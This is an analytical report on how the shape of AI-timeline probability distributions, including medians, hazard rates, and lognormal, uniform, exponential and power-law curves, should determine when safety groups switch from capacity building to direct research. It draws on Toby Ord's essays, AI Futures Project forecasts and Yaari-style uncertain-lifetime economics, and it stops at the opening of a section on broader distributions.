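# How the shape of AI timeline beliefs changes the best schedule for safety research

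## Timeline distributions and the choice between acting now and building up

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, for example by making sure a very capable system does what its developers intend. Many researchers expect AI to become capable enough to change civilisation, or to take control from humanity if its goals turn out to be wrong, and safety work finished after that point may be too late to help. Forecasts of when AI will reach that point, called AI timelines, range from next year to next century. The people who do or fund safety work must therefore decide how much effort to put into research now and how much into gathering the money, skills and people for more research later.

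A researcher with one free year can spend it doing research or teaching newcomers who will later do their own. Suppose, for illustration (own calculation), that her research is worth one unit and that her students will together produce one and a half units four years from now, or nothing if transformative AI exists by then. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, teaching is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 units, and she should teach. If she thinks the chance is 40%, teaching is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 units, and she should do the research. Both beliefs are compatible with a median date ten years away, so she can't choose from the median alone.

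### The terms

*Arrival* is the date when transformative AI first exists. Transformative AI means AI able to change civilisation, or to take over if it is misaligned (pursues goals its makers did not intend). Forecasters set different thresholds for this, which matters when comparing their numbers. A *timeline distribution* is the set of probabilities one person assigns to the possible arrival dates.

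There are two common ways to write such a distribution. The *density*, p(t), is the probability of arrival per year at time t, as seen from today. The *survival probability*, S(t), is the probability that arrival has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and falls at the rate p(t). The ratio p(t)/S(t) is the *hazard rate*, the yearly chance of arrival given that it has not happened yet. The *median* is the date at which S(t) reaches one half, and the *mode* is the most likely year, when the density peaks. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but timeline distributions are seldom symmetrical. Most have a long *right tail*, which is the probability placed on arrival long after the median.

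*Direct work* is research or policy work that itself lowers the risk. *Capacity building* means using money or labour now so that more direct work can happen later, as the teacher in the example does. A *schedule* divides resources between the two for each future year, and people follow it only until arrival. So if a schedule assigns w(t) units of direct work to year t, the chance that the work gets done is about S(t), and the expected amount of direct work before arrival is the sum of S(t) × w(t) over all years.

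The sum gives equal weight to a unit of work in 2027 and a unit in 2037, though there are good reasons to think they are not equally useful.

### Ord's reasons why the date of work matters

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked what makes an hour of work on existential risk worth more in one year than in another. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and AI was his main example.

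One consideration on Ord's list favours late work. He calls it nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have been more effective, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately has less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

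Against this he set four considerations in favour of early work.

- Course setting is finding out whether the whole effort is heading the right way. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes, because all the work after it benefits.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that cost little to keep up, such as a degree or political influence, or an organisation's becoming less likely to collapse.
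- Growth means using labour to obtain more labour. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Movement building (persuading other people to join the cause) can grow by double-digit percentages a year until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and Ord thought that one early hour of it could very well produce a hundred hours later.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that research must go through in order, as a builder must finish one storey before starting the next. Extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

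The growth argument is much stronger when a movement has more time to grow. To turn one hour into a hundred over 25 years, a movement needs to grow by about 20% a year, which is ambitious. To do it in four years, it would have to more than triple in size every year (own calculation), which is very unlikely. Ord acknowledged that fast growth can also change a movement's core values or make it more likely to fall apart.

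Of the four arguments on the list, only serial depth favors doing direct safety research early. Course setting, self-improvement and growth favor capacity building and closely related activities. Ord was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit of starting early compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

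He therefore advised people to put more of their effort over the next decade into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. Building general-purpose resources such as money, influence and committed supporters suited the early period best, because people could later direct them to whatever turned out to matter. He did allow for some early research, which can show whether a risk is credible, make the subject academically respectable and give a young movement something concrete to raise funds with. But he argued that this research, too, is justified by how it helps later work.

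### The dates behind the advice, and the verdict in 2026

Ord's recommendation depended on a forecast from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. Among respondents from the "Top 100" researchers in AI, the median year was 2050. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which he called a long time.

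This step has a weakness. If 2040 is the 50% date, half the probability lies before 2040, some of it possibly well before, and the argument as Ord stated it does not account for how that half is spread over the years. Within a day or so, a commenter under Ord's post raised a version of the problem, using the example of somebody who thinks AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50. If the safety field keeps growing, one researcher's contribution will be a larger share of the total if AI comes in 10 years, which is a reason to start research soon even though AI might take 50. A second early reply made the more practical objection that people join a movement that is doing interesting research, while one that only talks about future research attracts people who like to talk. The same reply added that concrete work teaches things that planning cannot, and that movements sometimes disband before they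 spend what they have saved.

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought the post back to the front of the Effective Altruism Forum and asked readers whether the previous decade's allocation had been correct. He also polled them on whether the community should have invested more in its own growth at the expense of research. The commenter Mjreard was wary of second-guessing a marked success, but thought that the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that people had repeatedly drained resources from projects that were growing well. Ulf Graf thought that more growth in the style of the School for Moral Ambition, an organisation that encourages people to take up careers of social value, might have been worth the investment. Clara Torres Latorre based her answer largely on her view that people with short timelines dominate the discussion more than is warranted.

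These opinions come from a handful of volunteers, none of whom estimated what extra growth would have achieved. Hindsight doesn't help much either. Transformative AI did not arrive between 2014 and 2024, so early arrival never cut the plan short, but somebody with a 2040 median should have expected that, and so should somebody who saw a 20% chance of arrival in that decade. The two would have had different reasons for concern in 2014. Judging the advice properly would require Ord's full distribution at the time and an estimate of how fast the field could have grown. Ord remarked at the end of his post that quantitative models might bring big gains.

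### Why one date is a poor summary

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He argues that expert disagreement means everyone should hold a broad distribution, because a narrow one implies that equally well-informed people are almost certainly wrong. He defines AI's arrival as the point of "civilisational changes", such as when AI could take over if it were misaligned, or when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it.

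His main example is the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster generally thought to have short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting the first AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. His mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such a system would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

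Ord also divided this distribution by US presidential terms. The first two columns below give his figures, and the other two are this report's calculations from them.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Survival probability at its end | Chance of arrival in the period, if January 2029 passes without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2029 | 28% | 72% | – |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 49% |
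| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 18% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – | 33% |

A plan made only for the most likely of these periods would, by Kokotajlo's estimate, have a 65% chance of being made for the wrong one. The last column also shows how the median shifts over time. If AI has not arrived by January 2029, the remaining 72% becomes the whole distribution, and its median falls just after January 2033. The median would then have moved from 2030 to 2033 without any other new evidence, and a schedule needs to allow for that shift.

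Ord's distribution has a similar shape but is much wider. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The interval starts about 9 years before his median and ends about 88 years after it. The two distributions overlap more than their medians of 2030 and 2038 suggest. Ord too thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, and Kokotajlo left at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, so each had reason to plan for the other's typical case.

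Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. His own distribution is consistent both with the claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and with the claim that ten or twenty years is more likely.

Confusion between mode and median has already caused trouble. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took the year for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord expects critics to treat the whole subject as discredited if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, which would be harsh, since the forecasters themselves had given it less than even odds of arriving by then.

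### Forecasts since March 2026

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord repeated the 2038 median and an 80% interval of roughly 3 to more than 100 years for the same kind of AI. When asked for the best single summary of when it will come, he said, "We don't know."

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed a great deal. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that revises its numbers every few months. The group tracks several milestones on the way to arrival. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update also brought forward the group's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating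 AI, the level used in Kokotajlo's distribution above, by about a year and a half. The group shortened its forecasts slightly again in August.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include Kokotajlo, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, compared with less than 27% in Kokotajlo's March distribution. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Under even Kokotajlo's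 August model, the most aggressive of the group's, an AI-driven speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance. This suggests that the August distribution was too narrow or that METR's estimate is too high, although an unlikely event may simply have happened.

Other observers have drawn weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He had already pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check one of the main things that could slow progress. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show it handling far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that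 the gap is growing.

Company leaders have mostly shortened their estimates. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) could be five to ten years away. By October 2026, he estimated it would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide.

Surveys and forecasting platforms show the same shortening and a very wide spread. A chart in Ord's essay for Forethought shows that the average forecast time until AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The community's distribution in March 2026 was still broad, with a long right tail. The essay also covers surveys by Grace and colleagues in 2022 and 2023, which asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would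 do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The predicted times fell by about 30% in a single year, while the 80% intervals of the pooled forecasts ran from years to centuries.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. These errors on short-range questions are some reason to shift group forecasts towards earlier dates, though they are weak evidence about how thick the right tail should be.

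Safety work needs to be scheduled to finish before people lose the ability to change the outcome, and no forecast quoted here is for exactly that event. Mowshowitz lists it separately from the automation of AI research and from any visible takeover. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company while the outside world looks much as before, and Ord's threshold might then be months or many years away.

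The other caution is that these forecasts are conditional. Since August the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner has to allow for the possibility that governments or companies do slow down. If she gives that a 25% chance, and thinks it would rule out arrival before 2028, the group's 35–65% becomes about 26–49% (own calculation). The remaining probability moves to later dates, which adds to the time in which capacity building can produce results.

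## The hazard rate and the moment to switch to direct work

The choice between direct work and capacity building in a given year depends on how fast capacity building increases resources and how likely arrival is before anyone can use them. Suppose a safety group has enough money and staff for 100 units of direct work, and a year of capacity building would give it enough for 110. If the group puts the chance of arrival during the year at 5%, the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 units, so it should build capacity. At 12%, the expected value is 0.88 × 110 = 96.8 units, so it should do the work now (own calculation).

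### Deriving the rule

The same comparison works for any date (own calculation). Let resources grow at a constant rate g, compounding continuously, so that one unit today becomes exp(gt) units after t years. At time t the group spends everything on direct work. Assume that the work takes effect at once and stays useful for good, but counts only if arrival comes later, which has probability S(t). The expected value of waiting until t is then

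V(t) = exp(gt) × S(t).

To find the best t, look at how fast V changes. The first factor grows at the rate g. The second falls by p(t) a year from a level of S(t), so its proportional rate of decline is p(t)/S(t), which is the hazard rate h(t). Therefore

V′(t)/V(t) = g − h(t).

V rises while the hazard rate h(t) is below the growth rate g and falls while it is above, so the group should build until h(t) passes g and then switch to direct work.

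The rule does not use the median, so the best time to switch can fall before or after it. Consider a group that puts the hazard at 2% today and expects it to rise by two percentage points a year. Its median is 7.4 years away. If its resources grow at 10% a year, it should switch after four years, when the hazard reaches 10%. If they grow at 20%, it should switch after nine years, and there is a 63% chance that arrival comes before it does any direct work. Waiting nine years still has the highest expected value, because in the other 37% of cases the group does about six times as much work as it could do today (own calculation).

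Some safety work, however, does not last. A set of tests written for one generation of AI models may be useless two generations later. The value of work with a very short useful life depends on the chance that arrival comes just after the group does it, which is proportional to the density p(t). The value of waiting until t is then proportional to exp(gt) × p(t), and it changes at the proportional rate g + p′(t)/p(t). At the mode, the density is momentarily flat, so the value is still rising at the rate g. It peaks later, when the density is falling at the rate g.

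In the example with 10% growth, the mode is about six years away, and the best date is nine years away for short-lived work and four years away for lasting work (own calculation). So a group that expects the hazard to rise should do the lasting work first and the work that will soon go out of date later. Most real projects fall between the two. If work stays useful for L years, the quantity to maximise is exp(gt) × [S(t) − S(t + L)], which approaches the first formula when L is very long and is proportional to the second when L is very short.

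### The hazards in two published forecasts

Forecasters rarely publish hazard rates, but an average hazard can be calculated from two survival probabilities. It is ln(S₁/S₂) divided by the number of years between two dates, where S₁ and S₂ are the probabilities of reaching the first and second date without arrival. Daniel Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, as reported in Ord's essay for Forethought, gives a 72% chance of reaching January 2029 without arrival. That is ln(1/0.72) = 0.33 over about 2.85 years, or 12% a year. The table, calculated for this report, applies the same method to the rest of his distribution and to Ord's.

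| Distribution and period | Survival probability, start to end | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 to January 2029 | 100% to 72% | 12% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2029 to January 2033 | 72% to 37% | 17% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2033 to January 2037 | 37% to 24% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2037 to March 2051 | 24% to 10% | 6% |
| Ord, first five years | 100% to 80% | 4.5% |
| Ord, from then to his median in 2038 | 80% to 50% | 7% |
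| Ord, from 2038 to a century from now | 50% to 10% | 2% |

At 10% growth, Kokotajlo should favour direct work this year because his hazard rate is above the growth rate, while Ord should favour building capacity because his is less than half the growth rate. At 20% growth, both should build capacity, since Kokotajlo's hazard rate averages only 17% even over his four highest-risk years.

The disagreement at 10% is smaller than it looks. Ord reads Kokotajlo's curve as giving a 10% chance of arrival within the first year, which is a hazard of 10.5%, so direct work is only slightly better for that year alone. They also define arrival differently. If AI reaches Ord's threshold after Kokotajlo's, part of the gap between 12% and 4.5% comes from the definitions.

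The best timing also depends on the kind of work. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, with 10% growth, short-lived work is better done in the presidential term that starts in January 2029 than in the current term or the one after that (own calculation). Someone with these beliefs should therefore do lasting research now and save some of the short-lived work for a few years.

### Which growth rate

Since the advice changes somewhere between 10% and 20%, a planner needs to know g for the resources she controls, and it varies widely between resources. Ord's 2014 guess that money in the stock market doubles over two or three decades implies growth of about 2% to 3.5% a year. That is lower than even his own hazard rate for the next five years, so under either distribution, someone who can build capacity only by holding shares should spend the money now (own calculation).

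A group of people can grow much faster than money. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. He and Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later. Starting from the two founders, membership grew by an average of about 50% a year (own calculation), well above every hazard in the table.

Giving What We Can's growth is a poor guide to what a typical project can expect, because Ord chose it for its success. It also started from almost nothing, when very high percentage growth is easiest to reach. The rule requires the growth that one more unit of resources would cause, and an extra recruiter at a large organisation may add little to growth that would have happened anyway.

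Ord also points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so a unit of direct work does more good today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The basic rule omits this effect but can be extended to include it (own calculation). If a unit of direct work loses value at a rate n each year because other people are joining the field, then V(t) = exp((g − n)t) × S(t), and the time to switch comes when h + n exceeds g. Suppose the field doubles in ten years and the value of an extra unit halves, which makes n about 7%. Ord's hazard of 4.5% is then high enough to favour direct work at 10% growth, because h + n is more than 11%.

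The adjustment can also go the other way. If Ord was right about nearsightedness, a unit of work gains value as the danger gets closer, which makes n smaller or even negative. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, and the difference could easily determine when someone with Ord's timelines should switch to direct work.

### When the hazard does not keep rising

The rule compares each moment only with the moment just after it. This finds the best date to switch if the hazard rises throughout, because V then has a single peak. But under many skewed curves, and for someone who expects arrival either soon or much later, the hazard rises and later falls. When it drops back below g, V starts to rise again, and a later date may be better than the first peak.

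Kokotajlo's distribution illustrates the problem. The table below gives the value of waiting until each date, compared with doing the work in March 2026 (own calculation).

| Date of the direct work | Survival probability | Value at 10% growth | Value at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| January 2029 | 72% | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| January 2033 | 37% | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| January 2037 | 24% | 0.71 | 2.10 |
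| March 2051 | 10% | 1.22 | 14.84 |

With resources growing 10% a year, waiting until 2051 is better than acting now, although waiting a few years is worse and waiting ten years is worse still. By 2051 the resources would be twelve times as large, which more than makes up for a 90% chance that arrival has already happened. The break-even date is about 2046. A planner who applies the rule only to the current year would miss this, because the hazard stays above 10% until 2037.

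In the column for 20% growth, the hazard stays below the growth rate, so V keeps rising. The formula then gives an even stranger result: the best schedule is to build for 25 years, even though there is still time to act in only one case in ten.

I would not take these late dates literally as advice, because two of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. The first is that growth continues at the same rate for decades. A movement that grows at 20% a year for 25 years ends up about 150 times as large, and most movements run out of easily interested people long before that. If growth stops in 2036, waiting past 2036 gains nothing. The second is that a thousand units of work in one year do exactly ten times as much good as a hundred.

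### Diminishing returns and the economics of uncertain lifetimes

Economists have long studied a very similar problem, which is how fast people should spend their savings when they don't know when they will die. In the standard treatment, *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) showed that the hazard of dying adds to the discount rate, the rate at which a person gives less weight to later enjoyment. Someone who discounts at 2% a year and has a 5% yearly hazard of dying should plan like an immortal who discounts at 7%.

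*Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) restates Yaari's model for a retiree with savings, a fixed interest rate and no wish to leave an inheritance. When the model is applied to safety work, AI's arrival replaces death, g replaces the interest rate, and direct work replaces spending. A planner who cares equally about work in every year has no discount rate of her own, so she discounts future work only by the hazard rate. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, another economic study of the problem, also assumes that consumers have no discount rate of their own.

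Unlike the safety group described so far, the retiree gets diminishing returns from her spending. A second dinner on the same evening is worth less to her than the first. Huang and colleagues describe this with a number γ (gamma). When she doubles her spending in a year, the value of the next dollar is divided by 2^γ, so it halves if γ = 1.

The effect on a schedule follows in a few steps (own calculation). Let w(t) be the amount of direct work in year t. An extra unit this year is worth w(0) to the power −γ. If the planner holds that unit back until year t, it becomes exp(gt) units, each useful with probability S(t) and worth w(t) to the power −γ. In the best schedule she cannot gain by moving a unit in either direction, so the two values must be equal. This gives

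w(t) = w(0) × V(t)^(1/γ).

With constant returns, the planner does all the direct work at the date when V(t) is highest, whereas with diminishing returns she does some at every date and more when V(t) is higher. In the second case, direct work grows at the rate (g − h)/γ while the hazard rate h is below the growth rate g, and shrinks afterwards. The larger γ is, the more evenly she spreads the work over time.

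Huang and colleagues give an example of how strong the smoothing can be. A 65-year-old has $100 in savings, and both her interest rate and her discount rate are 2.5%. With γ = 4, she spends $4.61 in the first year. If she is still alive at 90, she spends $3.59. At 100, an age she has only a 5% chance of reaching, she spends $2.18, nearly half as much as in the first year.

With diminishing returns, the two AI forecasts no longer lead to opposite advice. A planner using either one should split resources between direct work and growth, and only the proportions differ. If γ = 1 and the plan ends in 2051, the share for direct work in the first year is 1 divided by the expected number of years until arrival or 2051, whichever comes first. That is about 12% on Kokotajlo's March distribution and 7% on Ord's (own calculation, with a constant hazard between the dates in the table).

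The growth rate does not affect these two shares. Faster growth makes each saved unit more productive, but it also increases the total work done in later years, so an extra unit is worth less then. With γ = 1, the two effects cancel exactly. If returns diminish more slowly, faster growth is again a reason to wait.

Research may not behave like a retiree's spending. In Yaari's model, spending in one year doesn't reduce the value of spending in the next. Lasting research accumulates, however, and the returns may diminish with the total that exists when AI arrives. In that case the first few results matter most, and very few would exist if AI arrived early. The planner should then start direct work before the hazard reaches g, because she has more to lose from early arrival than the hazard alone indicates (own calculation).

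Unlike a retiree's money, which is no use to her after death, some safety resources may still be useful after transformative AI exists, for example if it arrives gradually and people can still correct its faults. That would make the effective hazard lower than the forecast hazard and favour building for longer. Yaari's retiree also cannot change her own death rate, whereas successful policy work might delay AI's arrival and so protect what others are building up.

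### Hazards that change with the news

The March figures are already out of date. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, which is an average hazard of 29% a year. By November he and his colleagues thought it likely to arrive in 2027, which requires a hazard of at least 60% a year. For AI that beats top experts across the board, the group's 35–65% chance before 2028 gives a hazard of roughly 40% to 90% a year. Applying the earlier 25% allowance for a deliberate slowdown still leaves a range of about 27% to 59% (own calculation).

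All these rates are above 20%, so a planner who accepts them should do direct work now under either growth rate. It is less clear whether a planner should accept them. METR's staff had 11 weeks of access to internal data at Anthropic for the report behind the November revision. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez notes that METR's range for the company's speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up was due to AI. The company data that Naam cites against such forecasts are a reason to lower the estimate of the near-term hazard, although he does not say by how much.

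More moderate forecasts can also push the hazard rate above the growth rate. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research nearly doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little below 30%. Spread over two to three years, this raises the annual hazard rate from 5–8% to 12–18% (own calculation). At 10% growth, this revision alone reverses the advice for the year, at least if full automation of AI research counts as arrival.

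In mid-November 2026, a planner needs to judge whether the chance of arrival before 2028 is higher than about 11%, if her resources grow at 10%, or about 20%, if they grow at 20% (own calculation), not which forecaster is right. If she counts a Superhuman AI Researcher as arrival, she would need to be very sceptical of the November forecasts to stay below either figure, but she might well stay below both if she counts only the point at which humans can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass that point in 2027. He also warns that a plan is no good if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback, which is another reason to keep some resources growing.

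Since forecasts move this much within a year, a planner might ask whether to hold resources back until she knows more. Huang and colleagues studied this question for retirees by comparing two people with the same survival curve today. One has a death rate that will follow a known path. The other's death rate will change unpredictably, but she can watch it and adjust her spending. They proved that, when the interest rate equals the discount rate, the second person should spend more at the start than the first if γ is above 1, less if it is below 1, and the same if γ = 1.

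The chance to react to changes in the hazard rate can justify either saving more now or spending more now. A planner can save so that she can spend heavily if the hazard jumps, or she can spend now and cut back if she turns out to have longer than expected. For a safety group, holding money back for a late surge makes sense only if a large amount of research in one year is nearly as productive per unit as a small amount. If extra researchers soon get in each other's way, the group should do more direct work early and slow down if advanced AI starts to look further off.

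Huang and colleagues found that the effect on retirees' spending was fairly small. The effect could be larger for AI safety, because the hazard implied by Kokotajlo's forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher at least doubled between August and November.

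## Lognormal, uniform and other curves with the same median

To use the hazard rule, a planner needs a probability for every future year, but few people have thought about their timelines in that much detail. Most can give a median and perhaps one more date, and they use a standard curve to get the other probabilities. The choice of curve largely determines the hazard over the next few years, and therefore the recommended schedule.

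### Four curves and the beliefs they express

The exponential curve is the simplest, because its hazard is the same in every year. If the median is M years away, the hazard is ln 2/M and the survival probability after t years is 2^(−t/M). The curve suits someone who thinks arrival depends on a discovery that could come at any time. If ten years pass without the discovery, her median is still M years away.

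A uniform curve spreads the probability evenly between today and a last date, L years away. After t years, the survival probability is 1 − t/L and the hazard is 1/(L − t), which climbs steeply as the last date approaches. A forecaster who uses this curve is certain that AI will arrive by the last date but has no idea when before then. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, advises against the uniform curve unless the forecaster has a good reason for choosing the last date. An arbitrary last date makes the probability for every year before it arbitrary too.

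Under a lognormal curve, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, so the forecaster thinks the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. The width, sigma, determines how far from the median she expects the wait to fall. With a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 4.5 and 22 years (own calculation). The hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then slowly declines.

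*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay about how fast philanthropists should spend, uses a lognormal as a compromise between an exponential and a power law. With a median of 30 years, an exponential leaves only a one in a thousand chance that the wait exceeds 300 years (own calculation), which is very confident for a forecast that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A power law puts much more probability on waits of thousands of years. Under a lognormal, the expected remaining wait first shrinks and then grows as people go longer without AGI, though the essay mentions only the growth. With a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.8, the average remaining wait falls from 13.8 years today to 11.2 in about year six, then grows (own calculation).

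The power-law curve describes someone who doesn't know what the hazard is. Davidson treats each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI, which he defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Every attempt has the same chance of success, but nobody knows the chance, so each failure is evidence that it is low. A forecaster who gave the first year a chance of 1/N should, after n failed years, give the next year a chance of

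1/(N + n/v).

Here v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, measures how firmly she held her first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates this with a first estimate of 1 in 100. A century of failure lowers it to 1 in 200 if v = 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v = 10. If v is extremely large, the estimate never moves, and the result is the exponential curve. Davidson rejects this because it would leave people just as hopeful after 10,000 years of failure as they were at the start. He prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, the survival probability is approximately M/(M + t), where M is the median.

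The estimated hazard falls even though AI isn't getting any harder to build. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a constant hazard of 20% a year and one of 2%, so her overall hazard today is 11%. If ten years pass without arrival, the higher hazard is much less likely to be the true one, and her overall hazard falls to 4.6%. If her beliefs instead cover every possible constant hazard, exponentially distributed with a mean of 10% a year, the probability that AI has not arrived after t years is exactly S(t) = 10/(10 + t) (own calculation).

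Demographers have long known about this effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) applies it to whether AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Data pooled from many tasks can't show whether they do, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same decline in failures. A planner has to act on her beliefs, so it doesn't matter to her whether a decline in the hazard is real or only in her beliefs.

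### The same median, four schedules

The table applies the hazard rule at two growth rates to curves that each have a median of ten years (own calculation). The power-law row uses the shape of Davidson's curve but puts AGI much sooner than his 2021 forecast, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. For his formula with v = 1 to give a median of ten years, a forecaster would have to start counting failures only about eight years ago, even if she had given the first year a 50% chance.

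| Curve, with a median of 10 years | Arrival within 3 years | Hazard today | Hazard in year 10 | Advice at 8% growth | Advice at 6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, sigma 0.8 | 7% | 0% | 10% | Build until about year 4.5 | Build until about year 3 |
| Uniform over 20 years | 15% | 5% | 10% | Build until year 7.5 | Build until year 3.3 |
| Exponential | 19% | 6.9% | 6.9% | Keep building | Direct work at once |
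| Power law, S = 10/(10 + t) | 23% | 10% | 5% | Direct work until year 2.5, then build | Direct work until year 6.7, then build |

The chance of arrival within three years is more than three times as high under the power law as under the lognormal. But a higher chance of early arrival does not always mean an earlier switch. The uniform curve has twice as much probability in the first three years as the lognormal, yet at 8% growth a planner who uses it builds three years longer. The uniform curve's hazard starts higher but rises more slowly, so it takes longer to pass the growth rate.

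The best schedule is most sensitive to the growth rate under the exponential curve. The hazard is constant at 6.9%, so the advice changes completely when growth moves from one side of that number to the other. A planner who believes in a constant hazard needs to know her growth rate to within a percentage point or two, and estimates of growth for movements and organisations are much less precise than that. However, a mistake does less harm the closer the growth rate is to the hazard.

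Under the power law, as under Kokotajlo's distribution, a planner who applies the rule one year at a time misses a better, later date. At 8% growth, the value of waiting dips to 98% of its starting level in year 2.5, recovers by about year 5.4 and then keeps rising. With constant returns, a planner who can count on decades of growth should therefore build from the start. With diminishing returns, she would keep direct work nearly constant for the first few years and then increase it (own calculation).

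All four curves give the same value for waiting until the median, ten years from now, though they can differ at every other date. The survival probability at the median is always one half, so the value of waiting ten years is exp(10g)/2 times the value of acting today, where g is the growth rate. This ratio is 1.11 at 8% growth and 0.91 at 6%.

A planner who can't decide between the curves can compare what she would gain or lose under each. At 8% growth, building for 4.5 years and then doing the work is worth 21% more than acting today under the lognormal, 11% more under the uniform and 5% more under the exponential, but 1% less under the power law. She therefore risks very little by building for a few years. At 6% growth, three years of building gains 12% under the lognormal and 2% under the uniform, but loses 3% under the exponential and 8% under the power law. If she gives the curves equal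 weight, these gains and losses nearly cancel out (own calculation).

The best time for work that soon goes out of date varies even more between the curves, because the value of such work depends on the density. At 8% growth, the best time for very short-lived work is about year 8 under the lognormal curve and just before year 20 under the uniform curve. Under the power law it is today, unless the planner is willing to wait about 40 years (own calculation). A group that builds safety tests for current AI models therefore has more reason to think about the shape of its timelines than one that trains researchers in methods that will last.

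### What a broader distribution changes

In an essay for Forethought, Ord urges people to hold broad timelines. Whether this should make them act sooner or later depends on how they broaden their timelines.

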